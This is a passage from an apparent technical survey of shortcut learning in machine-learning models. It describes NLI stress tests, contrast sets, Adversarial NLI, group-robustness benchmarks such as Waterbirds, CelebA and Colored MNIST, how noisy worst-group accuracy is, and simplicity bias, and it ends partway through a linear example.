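Other researchers built tests by changing existing examples. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 errors by the best sentence-encoding model on MultiNLI at the time, and attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to negation. They then added statements that are always true to MultiNLI pairs, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowers its word overlap with the premise, and adding "and false is not true" also introduces a negation.

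The accuracy of the model used for the error analysis fell from 74.2% to 47.2% with the first ending and to 39.5% with the second. Most of the loss therefore occurs without negation. Some of it may occur because the sentences are strange, although people still agreed with the correct label 91% of the time on the overlap test. The effect of negation is better estimated by the difference in accuracy between the two endings, which was 3 to 10 points across the six models tested.

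The six models did even worse on antonyms, with accuracy between 6% and 36% on pairs such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", which share nearly every word.

The model whose errors inspired the tests had the highest MultiNLI score of the six but the lowest scores on the overlap, negation, number and spelling tests. It may have scored low on these because they target its particular weaknesses, so the tests are not a neutral way to rank models.

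A low score also doesn't show whether a model can't handle a construction or has seen too few examples of it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of such tests, describes a method by Liu and colleagues that trains the model further on part of the stress test and measures whether it improves on the rest. The passives in HANS are a reason for caution with this method, since a model can improve on the remaining examples by learning a new shortcut that they share.

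### Contrast sets and edited pairs

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset creators edit some of their test examples by hand. The edits should be small and usually change the correct label, while keeping any artifacts in place. For example, "The boy has never been on a bicycle" contradicts the premise that a boy is riding a bicycle for the first time. Changing "bicycle" to "horse" makes the hypothesis neutral but keeps the word "never", so a model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will get the edited pair wrong.

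An original example's contrast set C(x) consists of such edited versions x′ with their correct labels y′. A model is consistent on the set if it gets all of them right:

$$\text{consistent}(f, x) = \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y' \text{ for all } (x', y') \in C(x)\big]$$

Consistency is stricter than ordinary accuracy, so the two scores are not comparable. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each example right would be consistent on only 41% of sets of four.

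Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets, including film reviews and descriptions of pictures. Models performed worse on these than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases. One person could produce roughly 1,000 edited examples in about a week, though this varied a lot. They point out that such tests can reveal a failure but can't prove that a model has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit. For example, BERT may not have learned the task even though it scored perfectly on HANS after extra training.

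Researchers have also trained models on edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava cite Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who had people write the edits by hand, and Joshi and He, who later found that the benefit depends on which kinds of edit the data contain.

### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. The researchers didn't choose a shortcut in advance. The workers saw the model's answer after each attempt, and could make up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. A pair that the model misclassified could enter the test set only if at least two people agreed on its label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again. Three rounds produced 162,865 training pairs and 3,200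 test pairs.

The workers wrote the first round against BERT and the other two against RoBERTa. The table shows both models' accuracy after training only on SNLI and MultiNLI. Random guessing would score 33% on the adversarial rounds.

| Model | MultiNLI, matched | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

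BERT scored 0% on the first test set because that set contains only pairs it had already got wrong. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on MultiNLI and did much better on the round aimed at BERT, but it did worse than BERT on the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa. The scores depend on which model the workers were trying to fool as well as on how difficult the inferences are. Gardner and colleagues avoided using a model to select their examples for this reason.

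Training on the adversarial data improved scores. A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds, along with SNLI, MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset, scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three rounds' test sets. Nie and colleagues also report that models given only the hypothesis do poorly on these test sets.

### Finding shortcuts automatically

Building HANS required someone to suspect first that models relied on word overlap. UNMASK, published by Ravuru and Srivastava in August 2026, instead uses a language model to propose patterns. The model proposed 625 for MultiNLI, and 172 remained after faulty and duplicate ones were removed. The researchers kept the ten that ranked highest in a statistical comparison with the labels of 5,000 pairs.

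Each pattern first goes through a screening that takes less work than the final test. The screening uses sentence pairs that contain the pattern but whose label differs from the one the pattern suggests. For negation, these are the pairs with a negated hypothesis that are not contradictions. Negation passes if the model predicts "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without negation. The final test edits the pattern out of sentence pairs. A model counts as relying on the pattern if its probability for the suggested label then falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

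All ten patterns passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, but one then failed the final test for BERT and four failed it for RoBERTa. The screening can't rule out that something else about those pairs misled the model, so the edits are necessary.

A model may still use a pattern that fails the final test. The pattern that failed for both models combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation did (7.9 points). But the test had only 27 distinct pairs, and the researchers estimated that it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. UNMASK also misses any shortcut that can't be written as a line of code, such as topic or writing style.

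Ravuru and Srivastava tested both models on HANS as well, averaging three runs of each.

| Model | All of HANS | Lexical overlap, rule wrong | Subsequence, rule wrong | Constituent, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52.4% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| RoBERTa | 74.5% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa seems to have largely solved the problem of word order through stronger pretraining, but it still does worse than guessing on the other two rules. Both networks are from before 2020 and are small by current standards, so these scores don't measure how large language models respond to prompts.

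The researchers also used the patterns to retrain the models. During training, their most successful method combines the main model with a simple model that takes only the patterns as input, so learning the patterns in the main model does less to reduce the training error. BERT's overall HANS score rose to 65.0% and RoBERTa's to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, but with a standard deviation of 18.5 points across only three runs.

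### How often such sentences occur in use

HANS can establish that a model fails on a construction, but not how much the failure matters, because its authors decided how many examples of each construction to include. Suppose that a share q of the pairs in some application have complete overlap without entailment, and that a model's accuracy on those pairs is A. They then reduce its overall accuracy by

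$$q\,(1 - A)$$

In the MultiNLI training set, about 0.07% of pairs have complete word overlap but no entailment, so a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Such pairs could be more common for a program that checks whether a summary's sentences follow from the original article. Summaries reuse the article's words, and a summary that swaps two names may have complete overlap and still be false. If such pairs made up 10% of the total and the model's accuracy on them were 16%, like BERT's on the lexical overlap pairs, it would lose 8.4 points.

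The value of A also depends on the application. HANS gives each template equal weight, but BERT's accuracy ranged from 0% on subject-object swaps to about 50% on clauses after "if" or "unless". Some templates must be rare in edited prose. For example, few writers would leave the comma out of "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived".

Adversarial NLI can't supply these frequencies either, because its workers were looking for errors. In the later rounds, about 8% of their attempts produced a confirmed error, but that rate measures how easily a determined person can fool the model. Estimating q and A for an application would require labeling a random sample of the sentence pairs it receives.

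## Benchmarks with labeled groups: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and their successors

HANS and similar challenge sets mostly test models trained on other data. To compare training methods, researchers also need to know the spurious attribute of every training example, so that they can sort the examples into groups and see how well each method performs on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues set up three benchmarks of this kind in 2019, and CivilComments later became a standard fourth.

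| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI, regrouped | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word in the hypothesis | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation (0.7%) |
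| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic identity | Usually 16, overlapping | About 269,000 | Depends on how identities are grouped |

### Waterbirds

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labeled with each bird's species and outline. They counted seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places dataset. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background.

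If the 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, the two published counts imply about 1,120 waterbirds and about 3,680 landbirds.

| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | About 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | About 180 | About 3,500 |

(The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives the shares of the two classes as 76.8% and 23.3%, but assigns the larger share to waterbirds by mistake.)

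The 95% is the share of each kind of bird that appears on its usual background. How well the background predicts the bird depends on the reverse, the share of images with each background that show its usual bird. This is about 85% for water and over 98% for land, because landbirds are much more common. Land is therefore a stronger cue than water, which is one reason to expect more errors on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on water. Waterbirds thus combines a spurious correlation with class imbalance, and a method might improve its score by addressing only the imbalance.

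Half of each kind of bird is on water and half on land in the test set and in the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as when to stop training. With the training set's proportions, there would be too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them reliably. The validation set, which is a quarter of the size of the training set, would contain about 14 of them, so a single image would change the group's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues stress that a real project would probably have only a skewed validation set, which would make it harder to choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

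Because the test set is balanced, a plain average over its images would give the mismatched birds far more weight than they have in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which estimates the accuracy on new images with the training proportions.

Every bird in Waterbirds is cut out and pasted onto its background, even when the background matches the bird. Rough edges therefore can't by themselves explain why a classifier does worse on a gull in a forest than on a gull at sea. The same-class images in ImageNet-9 control for rough edges in the same way.

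### Groups in existing datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as hair color, eyeglasses and smiling. Sagawa and colleagues kept its images and standard split, and used "blond hair" as the label and "male" as the spurious attribute. Their "dark" hair class includes everyone without the "blond hair" label.

As with "never" and contradiction, the correlation is one-sided. Few men in CelebA are blond, so a man's face is strong evidence against blond hair, but a woman's face is much weaker evidence for it because most of the women aren't blond either.

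The correlation between hair color and gender in CelebA comes from the photographs themselves, unlike the correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues created. Blond men may differ from blond women in hair length, makeup and photographic style as well as gender, so low accuracy on blond men doesn't show which of these differences caused the errors.

Sagawa and colleagues had to make a new split of MultiNLI because the official test labels are available only through an online leaderboard, which doesn't report accuracy by group. They combined the training and development data, shuffled them, and used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The larger test set makes accuracy estimates for rare groups more reliable. But models train on about half as many pairs as usual, so their scores aren't directly comparable with ordinary MultiNLI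 results.

The four negation words that define the groups are easy to search for, but they don't include "not" or contractions such as "isn't". As a result, "The boy has never been on a bicycle" and "The boy has not been on a bicycle" fall into different groups, although they mean nearly the same thing.

CivilComments contains reader comments from news sites, labeled by whether people judged them toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a gender, religion, race or other identity. Abusive comments often mention such identities, so a classifier may learn to flag harmless comments that mention them. The version in WILDS, a collection of benchmarks whose test data differs from the training data, has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

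These groups overlap, so their sizes don't add up to the size of the dataset. A comment about Muslim women, for example, belongs to the groups for both Muslims and women. Some researchers use only four groups, based on whether a comment mentions any identity. Their scores aren't comparable with those for 16 groups, and combining the identities can hide poor accuracy on one of them.

### Colored MNIST

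In Waterbirds, the bird is a better guide to the label than the background. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a dataset where the spurious attribute is the better guide during training. They started with MNIST, a collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits, and made each example as follows:

1. Give the digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and the digits 5–9 the preliminary label 1.
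2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label y.
3. Choose a color that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but switch to the other color with probability p.

The two training sets, called environments, differ only in p. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives p as 0.2 in the first environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test set. The table shows how often two simple rules give the right label.

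| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by the color | 80% | 90% | 10% |

A classifier could use both cues, but that wouldn't improve its answers on the training data. Take a green seven, where the digit suggests 1 and the color suggests 0. The probability that its label is 0 is

$$P(y=0 \mid \text{green seven}) = \frac{0.25\,(1-p)}{0.25\,(1-p) + 0.75\,p}$$

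The probability that a green seven has the label its color suggests is 57% in the first environment and 75% in the second, so color is the better guide in both. When the digit and the color agree, the label they both suggest is also the best guess. A classifier that minimizes its training errors will therefore always follow color. In the test set, the probability for the green seven falls to 4%. Arjovsky and colleagues found that empirical risk minimization (ERM) produced a classifier with high training accuracy and below-chance test accuracy.

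Colored MNIST poses a different problem from Waterbirds. A perfect bird recognizer would get every Waterbirds training image right, while a background rule would get 5% wrong, so a classifier that relies on the background is using the worse rule. In Colored MNIST, color is the better rule on the training data, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't change that. The only sign that color is unreliable is that its accuracy differs between the two training environments, while the digit's stays at 75%. A training method therefore needs a label for each image's environment, but it doesn't need color labels.

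The random flips in the second step are label noise, which Arjovsky and colleagues added to make the digit less predictive. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the flips also limit the ideal test accuracy to 75%. A classifier could beat that only by using the reversed color, so a score well above 75% would not be a success.

Descriptions of the dataset vary. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* gives 30,000 images per training environment and *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* gives 25,000. The difference may come from setting aside 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images for validation. *Fishr* (2021) swaps the two colors, which doesn't matter, but it also gives green digits in one environment a 90% chance of being 5–9. The 90% is the chance that their final label is 1, and only 70% of them are 5–9 because some labels were flipped.

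### Natural contexts: MetaShift and NICO++

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST contain artificially altered images. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) uses real photographs from Visual Genome, whose annotators had listed the objects in each picture. Liang and Zou sorted the photographs by class and context, such as "cat with sink" or "dog with frisbee", into 12,868 sets in 410 classes. Most contexts are other objects, but some are places, weather or properties such as color.

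Liang and Zou also measured how far apart two contexts are. They started from the overlap between two sets X and Y:

$$\text{overlap}(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}$$

The image sets "cat with sink" and "cat with faucet" overlap heavily because many pictures contain both objects. Liang and Zou linked sets whose overlap was above a threshold and calculated distances from the resulting network, so two sets can count as close if they share neighbors. In one experiment, they tested on dogs with a shelf and varied what appeared with the dogs in the training images. ERM accuracy was 84% after training on dogs with cabinets and beds, and 24% after training on dogs with boats and surfboards.

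A task more like Waterbirds uses 1,700 training photographs of cats and dogs, with most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. Indoor dogs and outdoor cats together make up 12%, 6% or 1% of the photographs (204, 102 or 17 images). The test set has 576 images and no such correlation. The photographs avoid the cutout problem, but indoor and outdoor pictures also differ in lighting and in what the animals are doing, so the task can't separate the effect of the background from the effects of these other differences.

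For *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) collected photographs of 80 categories of animals, plants, vehicles and other things in chosen contexts. All categories share ten contexts, such as grass and water, and each has ten more of its own. They searched the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", downloaded more than a million images and kept the 232,400 that two annotators approved. The shared contexts let researchers train on any set of category-context pairings and test on the rest, which the original NICO didn't allow for all categories.

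NICO++ mainly tests domain generalization, or performance in contexts absent from training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good test should change the images a lot but the relation between image and label very little. Colored MNIST doesn't meet this standard, because a green seven usually has the label 0 in training and 1 in the test set. In NICO++, the label stays the same when the context changes, so a dog in water is still labeled as a dog.

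NICO and MetaShift mostly leave researchers to choose which contexts go with which labels and how strongly, so two studies may both report results on MetaShift although they used different tasks. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) objects that neither collection creates explicit spurious correlations between contexts and labels. That isn't quite fair to MetaShift, which has a task with indoor cats and outdoor dogs.

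### Spawrious: generated images

Lynch and colleagues also argue that Waterbirds and CelebA have become too easy, since group DRO reaches about 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. With only two classes, a classifier can also often be right by luck. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 152,000 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis on six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). A second model captioned the pictures, and they discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog".

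In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in training. The table shows the hardest setting. The two percentages are for two training environments, as in Colored MNIST. The remaining 3% or 13% of each breed's pictures show a beach.

| Breed | Main training background | Test background |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle (97% or 87%) | Mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain (97% or 87%) | Snow |
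| Labrador | Snow (97% or 87%) | Desert |
| Corgi | Desert (97% or 87%) | Jungle |

A classifier that relies on the background will label every test bulldog a dachshund. Spawrious is also stricter than Waterbirds because it has no training images of bulldogs on mountains, while Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land. A method therefore can't improve its accuracy on bulldogs on mountains by giving that group's training images more weight.

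In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hardest setting, the training images show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis on mountains and in deserts. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test set. The background narrows the choice to two breeds, so a classifier must also use the dog's appearance. It can learn a lot about telling bulldogs from dachshunds and still label every test bulldog a labrador or a corgi.

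Each version has an easy, a medium and a hard setting. Lynch and colleagues chose these by testing ERM on different combinations of breeds and backgrounds, and they give no theoretical explanation for the order. A small network's ERM accuracy fell by 6.5 points from easy to hard in the one-to-one version, but by 25.5 points in the many-to-many version. Because the order is based on how a few networks performed, a different setting might be hardest for another kind of network.

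Generating the images avoids cut edges, but the generator may not always have drawn the requested breed, and a caption containing the word "dog" doesn't confirm that it did. The generator may also have drawn some breeds differently on different backgrounds, which would add unlabeled cues.

### UrbanCars: two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one labeled shortcut, but real photographs usually contain several cues. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, therefore built UrbanCars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. They pasted each car onto a city or country scene and placed next to it either a city object, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or a country object, such as a cow or horse.

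In training, the background and the second object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. The training set has 4,000 cars of each kind, which gives the following groups.

| Background | Second object | Share of training images | Images for each kind of car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Doesn't match | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
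| Matches | Doesn't match | 4.75% | 190 |
| Doesn't match | Doesn't match | 0.25% | 10 |

UrbanCars has equal numbers of images for its two car classes, so it doesn't have the class imbalance of Waterbirds. In its test set, car class isn't correlated with either cue. The test set has only 500 images, about 62 for each of the eight groups, so each image accounts for 1.6 points of its group's accuracy.

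Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the last row of the table, where both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore also report how far accuracy falls below the in-distribution accuracy when only the background is wrong, only the object is wrong, and both are wrong. For ERM, these gaps were 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points. The last gap is far larger than the other two combined, presumably because one correct cue often makes up for the wrong one. Testing either shortcut alone would make a network look much more robust than it is. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found the same pattern, with in-distribution accuracy of 98.5% and worst-group accuracy of 20.0%.

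The separate gaps also show whether a training method has reduced the network's reliance on one shortcut by increasing its reliance on the other. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

UrbanCars images consist of separate layers, so researchers can also change one cue exactly. Wang and Lu could remove the second object without inventing the scenery behind it. *Peel, Don't Whack* swapped one cue at a time and found that ERM's prediction changed in 22.9% of background swaps and 18.0% of object swaps.

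### The need for group labels

To build each of these benchmarks, someone had to identify the shortcut and find a way to record it. This was easy for the datasets that researchers built themselves. For CelebA and MetaShift, they used labels that others had already collected, and for MultiNLI a word search was enough. Shortcuts in medical data are often harder to record. For the pneumothorax X-rays, someone had to look for chest drains before anyone could calculate accuracy by group.

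Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples it classifies later. Some other methods train without group labels, but researchers still use the labels to choose settings. In their comparison on UrbanCars, Li and colleagues stopped training at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, even for methods that trained without shortcut labels. Calculating that accuracy required both shortcut labels for all 500 validation images. Results for methods "without group labels" may therefore be better than someone with no group labels at all could expect.

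The group labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four attributes that weren't the intended shortcut: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colors give 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely related to gender, and the researchers chose it because they already knew which shortcut they wanted to prevent, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when none of the labeled attributes is related to the shortcut.

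Labeling every attribute that might matter isn't practical either, because the number of groups grows too quickly. With C classes and k yes-or-no attributes, there are

$$C \cdot 2^k$$

groups. The rarest ones also shrink quickly. If each attribute independently matches the label 95% of the time, the share of examples in which all k mislead is 0.05 to the power of k. For three attributes, that is one image in 8,000, so a training set the size of UrbanCars would contain about one such image.

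Group labels can't include a shortcut that nobody has noticed. ImageNet had been a standard benchmark for more than a decade when Li and colleagues discovered that many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and that a standard network uses the watermark to recognize cartons.

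## Why average accuracy hides the failing group, and why training produces it

Average accuracy can hide a failing group because each group's errors count only in proportion to its share of the data:

$$1 - A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl(1 - A_g\bigr)$$

A group that makes up 1% of the data adds at most one percentage point to the average error, even if the classifier gets every example in it wrong.

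The table applies this to a rule that classifies the Waterbirds training images by background alone. It uses the group counts that researchers usually give, which add up to the published total of 4,795 and match the rounded shares of 73%, 4%, 1% and 22% in the poster *The Group Robustness is in the Details* by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues.

| Group | Images | Share of all images | Accuracy of the background rule | Points added to the average |
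|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 73.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 22.0 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | | 95.0 |

The rule knows nothing about birds and still scores 95.0%.

The same identity gives the lowest accuracy that a group can have for a given average:

$$A_g \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{n}{n_g}\,\bigl(1 - A_{\text{avg}}\bigr)$$

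If a classifier averages 97.3% on data with these proportions, its accuracy must be at least 96.3% on landbirds on land and at least 87.8% on waterbirds on water. Its accuracy on landbirds on water could be as low as about 30%, and it could misclassify every waterbird on land and still have the same average.

### Two averages from one test set

A rule that classifies birds by background alone scores 95% on the Waterbirds training set but 50% on the balanced test set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight their average test accuracy by each group's share of the training set.

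The choice of average also matters for classifiers that do use the bird. Suppose a classifier has accuracies of 99%, 90%, 60% and 95% on the four groups, in the order of the table. Its reweighted average is 97.3%. Its plain average over the balanced test images would be about 91%, assuming the usual mix of waterbirds and landbirds, so it would look much worse in a paper that reported the plain average. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues also reweight their averages, so their figures are comparable with the original ones.

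### What standard training achieves

Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a pretrained BERT model on MultiNLI. They compared ordinary settings with two ways of stopping a network from fitting its training data perfectly. The first strengthens the penalty λ‖θ‖² in the loss, which keeps the parameters θ small, to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The second is early stopping, which ends training after one pass through the images instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA, and after three passes instead of 20 for MultiNLI. The table shows the results for ERM.

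| Dataset | Training | Average, test | Worst group, test | Worst group, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% | 99.9% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 40.4% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 14.2% |
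| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 82.5% | 65.7% | 99.9% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 66.0% | 78.6% |

With ordinary training, the networks classify nearly every training example correctly, including those in the worst group, so checking training accuracy by group would not reveal the failure. It appears only when accuracy on new examples is measured separately for each group.

The worst groups also have little effect on the averages. Blond men are 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so classifying all of them correctly, instead of 41.1%, would raise average accuracy only from 94.8% to 95.3%. For waterbirds on land, the possible gain is also about half a point.

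CelebA's 94.8% average accuracy is less impressive given that always answering "not blond" would be right about 86% of the time. That estimate follows from Izmailov and colleagues' figure that 94% of the people labeled blond are women, which means the 1,387 blond men belong to a group of roughly 23,000 blond people. Gender alone can't improve on 86%, because most of the women aren't blond either, so the network must be using hair to reach 94.8%.

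### Choosing a model by its average

Someone choosing among the three CelebA models by average accuracy would pick the one with the strong penalty, even though another has higher worst-group accuracy. The other two differ by 0.2 points in average accuracy but by 16 points in worst-group accuracy.

On Waterbirds, the models rank in the same order by average and worst-group accuracy, but the average greatly understates the differences between them. The early-stopped network gets almost every example in its worst group wrong, yet its average of 93.8% is only 3.5 points below the fully trained network's. Its average is also slightly below the background rule's 95.0%.

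Choosing a model by worst-group accuracy helps somewhat, but most of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy remains. Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopping times and kept the ERM model with the best worst-group score on the validation set. It scored 63.7% on the worst group and 97.0% on average on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 94.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 82.8% on MultiNLI.

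### How noisy the worst-group score is

The worst-group score depends on few examples. If a group has n_g test examples and the classifier's true accuracy on such examples is A_g, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A_g\,(1 - A_g)}{n_g}}$$

Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for the 47.8% on CelebA, which implies about 180 images in the smallest test group. The accuracies themselves confirm this number, because 41.1%, 37.8% and 25.0% are exactly 74, 68 and 45 correct answers out of 180. For the ordinary model,

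$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.411 \times 0.589}{180}} \approx 0.037$$

The approximate 95% interval is therefore 34% to 48%. Under the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, a difference of six photographs that could easily be chance. Average accuracy rose by one point, with a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the results support a noticeable improvement in the average but not in the worst group. The drop to 25.0% with early stopping is a difference of 29 photographs, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

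To estimate accuracy on blond men with a standard error of one percentage point, a test set would need 2,500 of them if that accuracy is near 50%. If blond men were as rare in the test set as they are in CelebA, it would need nearly 300,000 photographs to include that many.

Taking the lowest of several measured group accuracies biases the worst-group score downward. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, with 180 test examples per group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points, so the lowest of the four will average about 77%. With 16 such groups, it would average about 75%. Worst-group scores from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable, even if the groups are equally hard.

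Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs. The hundred BERT runs tested on HANS scored very differently on some sentence constructions, so one run's score on a rare group may not be typical of the method.

### A preference for simple rules

Waterbirds is more puzzling than Colored MNIST because networks rely on the background even though it predicts the training labels less accurately than the bird itself does.

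Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that networks prefer whichever feature allows the simplest rule. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. In their example, color distinguishes white swans from bears, except polar bears, with only a cutoff between light and dark. Shape works almost perfectly but needs a complicated boundary.

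They then built datasets where this number is known. On the simplest feature, all examples of one class lie to one side of a single cutoff. On a more complex one, the two classes alternate in bands along a line, so separating five bands takes four pieces. Each feature predicts the label perfectly, and a network could use all of them.

To see which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer correlated with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when trained without the simple one.

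The same happened with images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. Four standard network designs relied only on the digit, so shuffling the photographs did not affect them. Yet one of these designs could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In the experiment closest to Waterbirds, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of labels correctly, while any one of the complex features could predict them all. The networks still used only the simple feature, and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they must have individually fitted many of the training examples that the simple feature gets wrong. Relying on the simple feature lowered even the average accuracy, and searching over learning rates and three other settings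 didn't help.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Of the d inputs in the data, one is a simple feature, one is a three-band feature and the rest are pure noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band feature, which have barely moved from their random starting values.

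This applies to real data only if spurious attributes are simpler than core features, which Shah and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is easy to accept for "never", since finding one word is simpler than comparing the meanings of two sentences. It is also plausible that a lake is a simpler feature than a gull, but that is harder to measure. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier evidence comes from partly artificial datasets because the field lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They supply a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

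Networks trained on Waterbirds do use the bird. If they ignored it, their worst-group accuracy would be near zero instead of 60.0%. Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ordinary Waterbirds network, using photographs with equal numbers from each group, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%. The earlier layers therefore already contained plenty of information about the bird, and the original final layer had given it too little weight. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, may have supplied some of that information.

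### A linear example

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because models also learn shortcuts when the core feature is as simple as the spurious one. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, a linear boundary on the core feature separates the classes perfectly, while the spurious feature has two values and doesn't always match the label.

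Their simplest task is small enough to solve by hand. In terms of birds, let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and make these assumptions:

- The bird feature is always right and equally clear: x_bird = y.
- The background feature is equally strong but matches the label in only 95% of photographs: x_back = y in those, and −y in the rest.
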